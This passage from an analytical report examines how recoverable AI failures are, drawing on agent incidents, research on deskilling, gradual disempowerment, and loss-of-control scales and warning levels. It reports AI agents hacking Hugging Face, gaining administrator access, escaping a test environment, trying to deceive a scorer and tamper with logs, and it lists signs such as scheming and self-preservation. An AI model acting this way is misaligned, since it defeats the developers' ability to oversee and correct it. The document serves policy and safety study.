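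A company that has released a model for download can take down its own download page and publish a repaired version, but people who have the old version can keep using it and pass it on. They can also retrain it, and fine-tuning experiments have found that a little further training can undo a model's good behaviour. OpenAI needed ten days from its first alarm to shut down the last known version of one model family, even though all the versions were on systems it controlled. No company could shut down copies on thousands of private computers.

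Publishing a model is therefore irreversible in the strict sense, because nothing the developer reduces or stops will make it the only holder again. This permanence prevents the developer from correcting a published model, but it is not necessarily harmful, because it also prevents the developer from withdrawing a useful one. Hugging Face, for example, could analyse the attack with GLM-5.2 because no provider could block the request.

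As with the redwood forest, waiting to release a model has an option value, which the developer has to weigh against what people would have done with the model in the meantime. The option value depends on what the developer expects to learn and on what others have already released. If an equally capable model is already available for download, waiting has almost no option value.

Old copies may also matter less over time. A flattering chatbot matters less once better ones are free, and people can secure their computers against attacks that an older model can carry out. But the old copy remains just as capable, so any decline in risk depends on defenders continuing to improve.

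### What stopping cost

Developers can stop training models as well as withdraw them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI moved staff to security and alignment and paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score, for the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August, while smaller runs tested whether the new safeguards worked. OpenAI (2026) had said in its first disclosure that tighter controls would come "at the cost of research velocity", and in August it described the work as a "significant cost" that had delayed its research. It gave no figure, so people outside the company cannot tell whether it lost a few weeks of progress or something more serious.

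These pauses are good evidence that people could still correct the systems. Engineers could halt the runs, delete the agents' accounts and lock the model away, and managers accepted the delay. But the agents do not seem to have been trying to prevent any of this. OpenAI wrote that all the evidence suggested they were fixated on solving their test, and Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The agents did gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, the kind of access engineers use to shut things down, but they did not use it against the people responsible for stopping them.

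People who can stop an AI system may still be slow to do so. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The state of California alleges in a lawsuit, described by IBTimes UK, that another agent escaped its test environment during a training run on 20 September. It alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before people intervened. No court has tested the claim. If it is accurate, OpenAI's detection had improved a great deal since May, but its response had not kept up. OpenAI says that it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger an automatic shutdown.

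A pause also works only on machines that the developer controls. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Nothing on that scale has happened. If it did, no single company could clean up the damage by pausing its training, because the owners of all the hijacked machines would have to act.

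### The incidents on the five measures

In the table, the driver is whatever the developer was running that caused the harm, such as an update or a test. The recovery time starts when somebody begins to reverse it.

| Incident | How far the driver must fall | Recovery time | Cost | Remaining loss | Means of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | To the previous version | About 24 hours | Other changes in the same update | Whatever users did with the model's encouragement | Intact: OpenAI had the earlier version |
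| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Cleaning the shared software was not enough; OpenAI had to stop the tests and the model | Hours to remove accounts; ten days to shut down the last version of the model | Rebuilt systems and delayed training | Four private code repositories copied; some private data made public | Mostly intact, though agents gained administrator access and commercial models blocked the victim's analysis |
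| Three organisations, found July 2026 | Tests stopped | About an hour to remove the package; clean-up at the victims still under way six days after discovery | Suspended tests and work for the victims | Exposure of several hundred rows of data; 15 systems had run the package | Intact but unused for about three months |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Nothing left to reduce, since the intrusion was over | Five days from OpenAI's email to confirmation of the weakness | A government taskforce and a review | Copies of non-public files | Intact but unused for up to 83 days, until OpenAI's email |
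| Publication of model weights | No reduction is enough | Never | No price buys a recall | The developer's sole control of the model | Gone for every copy already downloaded |

In the AI incidents, developers restored their own systems in hours or days, but most of what they could not restore was outside those systems, in other people's data and decisions. The speed of a rollback is therefore a poor measure of that damage. Lake Veluwe followed almost the opposite pattern, taking seventeen years to clear but showing no obvious lasting loss.

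### What incident reports leave out

The cases above are a poor sample of AI failures because developers choose most of what becomes public. When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, it said in its complaint that the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK cautions that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI rejected the charge that it had systematically neglected safety and said that every large developer faces such risks. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) gives a much larger figure, covering OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers, but the figures probably count different things. Without a common definition of an incident, nobody can calculate what share of failures proved easy to reverse.

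Developers also wrote most of the accounts. The main outside check on the Hugging Face attack is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That excluded the missed warnings of May and June, the weeks that matter most for judging whether OpenAI could have corrected the problem earlier.

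Counting public records does not solve this. For example, AI Incident Database's *Anthropic Research Model Reportedly Scanned 9,000 Targets and Compromised Real Company's Application* (2026) draws on press coverage of Anthropic's own post, so it adds no independent evidence. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst, or at least review the findings. OpenAI has since agreed to let four outside groups study its internal systems. One of them, Apollo Research, may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

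A record of recent incidents also makes detection look faster than it is, because it omits breaches that nobody has found yet. Suppose a company's agents cause ten breaches a month for a year, and somebody notices half of them within a month and the other half only after two years. At the end of the year, the record would contain about 55 breaches, all caught within a month, and none of the 60 slow ones. Likewise, a 2026 breach that takes two years to find will not appear in the real record until 2028. Agents may also damage the evidence. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher who worked with METR, writes in a summary of their report that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that their attempts to deceive the test's scorer included trying to tamper with logs.

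The record is also limited by survival, because an AI failure that destroyed every means of correction might leave nobody to report it. The absence of such reports is therefore very weak evidence about how likely such a failure is. The record is better evidence about disasters that people would survive and notice, such as an AI system cutting off a region's electricity for a month. But even then, people propose explanations for dramatic failures before anyone has evidence. In November 2026, after outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, the homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence could be responsible, although he said he was 98 per cent certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK, investigations pointed to a network-capacity problem at Microsoft, a software bug at the bank and a router installation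 at the regulator.

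## Dependence on AI and the loss of human skill and control

An outage does less harm where people can still do the work by hand. Engineers can often restart a failed AI system within hours, but staff who stopped practising years ago may need months to regain their skill, and a hospital can't restore its doctors' earlier skills from a backup. Dependence is therefore the AI failure that most resembles a lake with hysteresis. The driver is how much work people hand over to AI, and the state is how well they can manage without it. The two may reinforce each other, because people who have lost a skill have more reason to hand over the work that needs it. If so, taking the AI away might not bring the skill back.

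Managers can often cut a lake's phosphorus below the level that caused a collapse, but AI use cannot go below zero. If skill stays low after people stop using AI entirely, they have to rebuild it directly.

### A model of lost capacity

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, puts this worry into an equation. It tracks z, the "adaptive capacity" of a worker, firm or research team, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adaptive capacity is the ability to diagnose unfamiliar problems and find new ways of working. People maintain it by exploring, which includes working out a diagnosis for themselves, trying alternatives and correcting mistakes. The amount they explore is s, also between 0 and 1. In the simplest version,

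dz/dt = ηsz²(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

The first term is the capacity people build through practice, the second is the capacity they lose through lack of it, and η and ρ set how fast each happens. AI affects capacity through s. If AI supplies finished answers, people explore less, so they build less capacity and lose more.

The threshold comes from the square in the first term. When capacity is already low, halving it halves the loss but cuts the gain from the same practice to about a quarter. Battu assumes this because people rebuild a skill with the help of mentors, routines and earlier knowledge, which disappear along with the skill. Below a certain level of capacity, the loss outweighs the gain even if people explore as much as they did before AI.

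In Battu's illustration, η is 4, ρ is 1, and s falls from 0.85 without AI to 0.25 at full use. Without AI, capacity settles at 0.954 and the threshold is 0.046. At half of full use, capacity settles at 0.71 and the threshold is 0.29. The two levels meet and disappear at about 58 per cent of full use, as at the fold in the lake equation. Above that, capacity declines towards zero from any starting point.

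Suppose an organisation starts at 0.954, uses AI at full intensity for a while, and then stops completely. One unit of time is how long capacity would take to fall by 63 per cent if nobody explored.

| Length of full AI use | Capacity at the end | After AI use stops |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 0.19 | Back to 0.9 in about 3 units |
| 5 units | 0.05 | Back to 0.9 in about 20 units |
| 5.5 units | 0.035 | Keeps falling towards zero |

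The dividing line is at about 5.1 units. Two organisations just on either side of it would look almost the same on the day they gave up AI, and neither would improve much for some time afterwards. The one past the line could still recover if its staff explored more than they used to. With s at 0.95, the threshold would drop to about 0.013, and after about three units capacity would pass 0.046, the level from which ordinary work could sustain the rest of the recovery. Battu suggests apprenticeships, protected practice and having people attempt a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer.

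Managers might not notice the decline as it happened. In the model, the chance of escaping an outdated routine is roughly proportional to exp(−c/z), where z is capacity and c measures how hard the change is. If c is 1, a fall in capacity from 0.8 to 0.4 makes escape about 3.5 times less likely, and a further fall to 0.2 makes it another 12 times less likely. Output on familiar tasks could stay high throughout, because people can do those tasks without leaving the routine.

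This theory has not been validated in the field, and Battu describes the figures as "not calibrated estimates". The hysteresis also depends on the assumption behind squaring z. If the exponent on z were below 1, practice would rebuild capacity fastest when little was left, and skill would recover smoothly once the AI was gone. That may be the better assumption for a single person, since somebody who once spoke good French usually relearns it faster than a beginner learns it. Battu's assumption is more plausible for a profession. Once the last people who learned to work unaided have retired, nobody is left to train the next group, much as a plant community cannot regrow after the seed in its soil has gone.

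Whether AI raises or lowers human capacity also depends on how people use it. A system that offers competing explanations and leaves the judgement to the user could increase exploration, and capacity would then rise with use. But users who want quick answers have little reason to choose such a system. Each user gets the whole benefit of working faster but shares the harm of a less capable profession with others, as with the two communities that pollute a shared lake. In the model, people left to themselves adopt more AI than would be best for everyone.

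Battu proposes testing for hysteresis directly by bringing groups to the same final level of AI use by different routes, then comparing their performance on unfamiliar problems. If only current use matters, the groups will perform alike, whereas hysteresis would make their performance depend on their past use too.

### Doctors before, during and after AI

The best field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could turn into cancer, such as adenomas. Some hospitals use AI systems that mark suspicious growths on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

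In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 but continued to do some examinations without it. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of about a fifth.

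The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The paper does not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find, and Zhou worries about differences between the two groups of patients. One difference makes the result look stronger, because the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, and that should have raised detection. However, the average number of adenomas found per examination fell by an amount that could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas found did not change.

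Even if the doctors did find fewer growths, they may not have lost a skill. In a reply titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest "skill reallocation", in which doctors who can rely on a tool to spot growths give more attention to other parts of the examination. On this view, the change becomes dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off. Budzyń and colleagues answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses. They added that doctors in the comparison groups of randomised trials might already have lost some skill through using AI, in which case the trials would exaggerate its benefit.

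The Polish centres were still using AI in other examinations, so the study could not show whether skill returns after AI is removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more.

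Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent after its removal. Part of the remaining gain arose because the three doctors with the lowest rates did far fewer examinations in the last phase. When the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same in the last phase as in the first. The six experienced doctors did not improve with AI and showed no clear decline afterwards, with rates of 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent before, during and after its use. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear over time once the AI is gone.

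That reading is plausible but not proven, because the trial never measured how the doctors performed without AI during the middle phase, and so recorded neither a loss nor a recovery. The experienced doctors may have ignored the system and had no loss to recover from. The less experienced ones were still learning, and some seventeen months passed on average between the first phase and the last, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. The three doctors with the lowest rates did at most 25 examinations each in the last phase, too few to show a modest change. The trial also left small growths out of its count, although AI helps most with those.

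The trial puts a rough limit on the size of any lasting damage. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), before adjustment for differences between patients. The Polish figure, which was adjusted for such differences, was 0.69, below that range. If the two measures are comparable, a loss as large as the Polish one did not persist in Norway.

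Training with AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures in their later work, though six doctors are too few to settle much. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on AI and diagnosis across medicine, found direct evidence of lost unaided skill only in the Polish study, and classed that evidence as an early signal. Sánchez concludes that existing studies do not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

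Laboratory experiments can remove AI at a set time, but they are much shorter. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants solved fraction problems, and some had AI help for the first 12. With help, they solved more problems than the control group and gave up less often. Afterwards they solved 57 per cent of problems on average, fewer than the control group, and skipped more. The rise in skipping suggests that some of the drop came from a loss of patience, which could pass quickly.

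In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help, and varied the cost of asking. When the cost was lower, people asked more often. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and their results with AI had made them look more capable than they proved to be. People who were already struggling may have been the ones who asked, so this comparison isolates the effect of AI less cleanly than the varied cost does. Whatever the cause, an employer who judged staff by their output with AI would overestimate how well they would cope with an outage.

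These results support the modest claim that people often perform worse without AI shortly after relying on it. None shows a threshold, and the one trial that removed AI from working doctors found no lasting decline. The studies cover a few years at most, whereas the strongest argument for hysteresis concerns what happens to a profession when its teachers retire.

### Gradual disempowerment

A society could also lose the ability to steer its economy and government. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without a sudden jump in what AI can do or any AI trying to seize power.

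They argue that present institutions serve people partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but mostly because institutions need people. Payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of the American economy and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so firms have to pay workers and please customers, and states have to keep taxpayers productive. No one designed this as a safeguard, and it weakens if machines can do the work. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.

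Competition pushes firms to depend on AI. A firm that insists on close human supervision may lose to one that doesn't, and investors prefer workers that a company can copy. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop learning a skill because they expect AI to take it over. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary, which confirms the expectation. Skills could therefore start to decline before anybody has used AI for the work, so a count of current AI use would understate the pressure on human skills.

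They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a state income, but decide less and less of what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to pay for land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. Relative disempowerment could look like success for a long time because growth would be rapid.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of control could be irreversible because institutions normally correct one another. Voters can restrain companies, and unions or the press can embarrass a government. If AI weakens all of these institutions together, it is not obvious where correction would start. Companies that gain from replacing people would use some of the money to influence laws and opinion, which would help them replace more people. Of the five measures, the relevant one is whether the means of correction survive.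 Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making each AI system do what its designers want would not be enough.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a takeover by a hostile machine. An accumulative one builds up from lesser harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption, which wear down a society's resilience. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes that process as ending when a critical event sets off a catastrophe the society could once have withstood. Lake Apopka collapsed in the same way. The distinction matters for judging recoverability because each harm could be reversible by itself even if the combination is not.

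### Retraining, switching and legislating

Both accounts face the objection that people would notice and respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, points out that all the feedbacks in their scenarios make matters worse. The lake equation includes a term for losing phosphorus, but their scenarios have no comparable restraint, and society slides into catastrophe with little opposition.

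One response is to retrain people, which worked after earlier inventions because machines took over particular tasks and people moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may compete in nearly all mental work, leaving people little to move on to. That argument concerns jobs, however, and a society could still pay some people to keep a skill that the market no longer rewards, as the proposal for AI-free practice in hospitals implies. The cost would be modest for doctors, who are still at work and can switch the system off for a day, but much greater for a skill that nobody has practised for twenty years.

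Customers can also change supplier. Hugging Face did so when commercial models blocked its requests, and models that anyone can download make this easier. But a doctor who replaces one detection system with another still gets no practice working unaided, so switching ends dependence on one company but not on AI. Switching can also be hard. Jedlička describes how technologies become locked in through sunk costs, habits and the need to match what others use. Before the Civil War, American railways ran on more than twenty incompatible gauges. They did move to a common one, but it took the Union's victory to speed up the change.

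Laws are the strongest of the three responses because they can bind every competitor at once. Britain settled its dispute over railway gauges with an Act of Parliament in 1846. Jedlička expects resistance to AI to grow, and cites the Hollywood writers who bargained for rules on its use in 2023. He also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union regulating more strictly than the United States and China controlling deployment through the Communist Party. If he is right, some countries would keep skills and institutions that others had lost and could help to restore them, like the yeast kept in another flask. Disempowerment would then be neither global nor permanent, contrary to what Kulveit and colleagues say.

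Jedlička's own examples weaken his objection somewhat. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 but had little lasting effect on its use. Jedlička also foresees a bloc of workers and investors who depend on AI and defend its expansion, which is close to the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Organised opposition makes a smooth loss of human control unlikely, but it wouldn't necessarily win. The disagreement is about speed, because legislators can act while voters still matter to them and companies still need staff, and the argument for irreversibility applies only if they wait until neither is true.

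### Indicators from ecology

It would help to measure how close a society is to such a point. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) propose assessing the risks of AI with indicators derived from theoretical ecology. They illustrate the method by deriving three indicators from models of populations and ecosystems. They also discuss the method's limitations and its possible implications for governance.

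An indicator of this kind can measure only what its model contains. Ecologists already know what counts as a fish and as a death, but for AI somebody first has to decide what counts as an individual and what adds to or removes from the population. Different decisions would give different readings. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), a separate study, illustrates these decisions with a population of AI agents that attack computer systems and gain resources when they succeed, while defenders remove some of them. If the agents work alone, the population grows only if each agent is capable enough. If they collaborate, gains outpace losses once the population exceeds a critical size, even though no single agent has become more capable.

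In a model with such a threshold, defenders would not have to find every agent, because once they pushed the population below the critical size, the rest would dwindle. They would need a good estimate of that size, however, and the study proposes finding it by gradually releasing larger groups and testing how their abilities grow. A count of agents would also not show whether people could manage without them.

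Battu suggests testing for this by increasing and then withdrawing AI, measuring how people cope with unfamiliar problems at each stage, and giving extra training to a randomly chosen part of the group. Hospitals, like lakes, suit such an experiment because some can serve as controls and a decline in one need not spread to the others. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe would involve the whole world economy, so there would be no control group and no second trial.

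## Published scales for the recoverability of AI failures

Officials may have to respond to an AI failure long before anyone can run such experiments on a whole economy. Since 2025, several organisations have published scales and definitions that could help officials distinguish minor failures from emergencies. Most take some account of whether people can regain control, but in such different ways that the same failure can rank low on one scale and high on another.

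### Apollo Research's three grades

The most detailed scale is in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The playbook describes each failure by its severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and its persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. Interrupting the harm means both stopping the AI system from doing more damage and halting whatever it has already set in motion.

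One published scale sorts failures into three grades. Deviation covers events that cause some harm but are easy to contain, such as a coding agent deleting a company's database against instructions. Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, though this may take a great deal of money and effort. Strict loss of control covers permanent harm of the greatest possible severity, with human extinction as the main example.

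The grades come from disasters that other writers had imagined. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that explained in detail how an outcome came about and fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. They kept the 12 whose economic cost they could estimate, and turned each cost into a score out of 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

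Each tenfold increase in cost therefore adds about 6.8 points. Their estimates give these scores:

| Outcome | Basis of the estimate | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | Average of the world's total wealth and a sum based on $50,000 a life | $543.5 trillion | 100 |
| An AI system releases a lethal virus | Death of 25–35 per cent of people, at $50,000 a life | $120 trillion | 96 |
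| People shut down an economy run by AI, causing decades of hardship | Fall in world output, 1929–32 | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| Terrorists release biological weapons with an AI system's help | Covid-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| A security system locks staff out of hospitals and ports | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole United States | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| AI-directed forces start a regional conflict | Forecasts for a war over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
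| Systems running the electricity grid cause blackouts | Three months of shortages in the EU and United States | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | One year of extra medical costs | $6.3 billion | 66 |
| An AI system copies itself and steals from banks | The "billions" in the scenario | $3 billion | 64 |

Stix and colleagues put the line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion, or 62 points. They started from a 2011 American assessment of national risks, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. For attacks on physical infrastructure, the same assessment used $100 million. Stix and colleagues found no published figure for the upper boundary, so they drew that line for illustration, and they say none of the boundaries is exact.

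Eight of the 12 scenarios fell into the Bounded grade, four into Strict and none into Deviation. Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" should not cover minor events, including the AI failures that had occurred by 2025. The scenarios show how writers use the term, but people who write about the dangers of advanced AI have little reason to imagine small failures, so the absence of such failures is weak evidence about where a regulator should draw the line.

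### The trouble with measuring persistence in dollars

Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both axes of the graph. The scenarios seldom explain how hard the harm would be to interrupt, and the researchers considered the two figures "quasi-equivalent" in these cases. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal, so the graph contains no more information than a list of costs.

Stix and colleagues defend substituting persistence for severity with evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more. But a short event can also do great damage, and a permanent one can do little. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had already noted that an irreversible loss of control over some systems "is not necessarily catastrophic". Publishing a model's weights is also permanent, whether or not anyone misuses them. Stix and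 colleagues list cases where severity and persistence diverge as a subject for future research.

The cost estimates also leave out much of the scenarios' duration. For the scenario with "decades" of hardship, the estimate applies the 15 per cent fall in world output from 1929 to 1932 to a single year's output, and the paper calls the result extremely conservative. Twenty years of the same loss would cost about $334 trillion and score 98.5 instead of 90. That is almost the same score as extinction, although people in the hardship scenario survive and could rebuild. The email assistant's cost likewise covers one year, although people in that scenario take years to notice the problem.

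The logarithmic scale also makes recoverable and unrecoverable disasters look similar. A pandemic that kills about 30 per cent of humanity scores 96 and extinction scores 100, because extinction costs only about 4.5 times as much on these assumptions. But the survivors of the pandemic could recover, and that matters far more than the four-point difference suggests.

Even an accurate measure of persistence would not show how recoverable a failure is. Persistence concerns interrupting the harm, which Stix and colleagues compare to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall without standing the fallen ones back up. By that definition, the extinction of the passenger pigeon was not persistent, since the hunting of wild birds ended when none were left. Apollo's persistence therefore omits two of the five measures used for lakes and AI incidents, remaining loss and repair time.

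A more direct measure would be how long people took to stop the AI system and, separately, how long they took to halt the process it had started. An investigator could establish both times after an incident, but estimating them in advance is harder. A hospital could time its staff disconnecting a system in a drill, but the result would be a poor guide to how long it would take to stop a system that resisted.

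The scale also does not cover a loss of control that people survive but cannot reverse. Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain. One of their 12 scenarios is about permanent disempowerment, but they priced it as extinction because the scenario's author thought extinction was its most likely form. The graph omits the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cites the view that losing control is a harm in itself, alongside death or financial loss. Measured in dollars, that harm would be zero until it reduced somebody's income or wealth.

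Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the size of a catastrophe from the failure to recover. They write the chance of a permanent loss that follows a catastrophe as

P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

where Q is the chance that people avoid every permanent loss, given that the catastrophe happens. They add a separate term for permanent losses that arrive without a catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment.

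Q, the share of catastrophes that people recover from, can fall while the world gets safer. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe and that one of those 10 is permanent, so Q is 0.9. A safeguard that prevents eight of the nine recoverable catastrophes lowers Q to 0.5, even though catastrophes become a fifth as likely and permanent ones no more likely. A government that judged its safeguards by Q could therefore abandon a good one.

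Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against treating a long failure to recover as proof of permanence. If a society has not recovered after ten years, they would report only that. They would call the loss irreversible only if they could explain why every realistic route back has closed. The same rule applies to a lake in a long transient.

### The state of vulnerability

Apollo's report also covers the period before a failure. Stix and colleagues say that society is in a "state of vulnerability" when an AI system has, or could get without further human help, enough ability, resources and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They compare it to an assembled bomb that needs only a spark. The spark would be a malfunction, caused by the system pursuing goals that people did not intend or by an ordinary fault. Society could reach this state by giving useful systems more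 and more access, or a system could exploit weaknesses to gain the access itself.

Lake Apopka was in a similar condition before the 1947 hurricane. The three grades apply only to events, so they would not cover gradual weakening like this. The idea of vulnerability gives officials a reason to track how much access AI systems have, even in a year without incidents.

Stix and colleagues then argue that a vulnerable society will almost certainly suffer a loss of control eventually, because nobody can guarantee that a malfunction will never happen. But a chance above zero isn't enough to support that conclusion. If the chance is 1 per cent every year, it reaches 63 per cent over a century. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves each year as safeguards improve, it never reaches 2 per cent in total. Stix and colleagues think that each change in a system or its surroundings brings a new risk of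 malfunction. That is a good reason to doubt that the chance would fall so steadily, but it doesn't make a loss of control inevitable.

The argument also assumes that society stays vulnerable. People could end that vulnerability by taking away AI systems' access, which would be easy for a system that sorts email and hard for one that does work no employee can do anymore. Stix and colleagues advise developers to give systems only the access a task needs. Where society is already vulnerable, they recommend monitoring, testing and emergency plans to keep the failure "suspended" indefinitely.

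### What official definitions require

Stix and colleagues compared two definitions of loss of control that had each gone through wide consultation. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models (2025) describes the risk as coming from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues read this as not implying that the loss is irreversible. Taken literally, the definition would cover a model that cheats on a test. They think regulators should read it more narrowly, because the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, and a systemic risk must significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread widely.

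The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues noticed that this left unclear whether a failure would count if people could regain control only with extreme difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) replaced the phrase with a requirement that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Failures that people can reverse at enormous cost now clearly count, so part of Apollo's comparison is out of date. The definitions still differ, because only the EU's could include failures that people can reverse at little cost.

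The change also calls for a different kind of judgement. Whether there is a clear path depends on what people know at the time, and engineers may find one a week later, but whether recovery is impossible depends on facts that may stay unknown for years. Neither edition's definition gives a sum of money or a length of time that would make recovery "extremely costly".

American lawmakers have paid less attention to permanence. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, that includes a chatbot that ignores a request to be brief. California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the critical incidents developers have to report.

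The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, counts a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure as one kind of "serious incident", which providers of high-risk systems must report within two days of becoming aware of it. The Act does not define "irreversible". Read strictly, the clause would almost never apply, because engineers nearly always restore power or water eventually, and nobody could be sure of the exceptions within two days. The clause is practical only if regulators read "irreversible" as something like "not quickly reversible".

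Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most writers on the subject never define control. Their own definition is the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Control over things is not enough, since a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry. To keep control, people must be able to set and revise their goals, notice what is happening and act on it, cope with disturbances, and keep the parts of their organisation working towards compatible ends.

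On this account, control depends on the level of the goal and on whose goal it is. A shop that loses control of its stock system may still serve its customers, and one group can control a situation that another has lost control of. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, because the system disrupts their work. Whether control can be regained therefore depends on who would regain it and over what.

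The definition is useful for describing a failure but too broad to trigger an emergency response. Chin and colleagues point out that, under their definition, AI well short of superintelligence has long had the potential to make people lose control. Of the abilities they list, revising goals is closest to the measure of whether the means of correction survive, because people who cannot change their goals cannot correct a mistaken one.

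### Warning levels and response plans

The warning levels in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. The institute, an American policy organisation, lists seven signs to watch for:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations
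- gradual drift in a model's behaviour

It describes five warning levels above a Level 0 of normal operation. At Level 1, the signs appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign. Level 3 covers repeated incidents with a consistent pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control mechanisms have failed fundamentally, corrective measures do not work, and harm is large with few ways to contain it.

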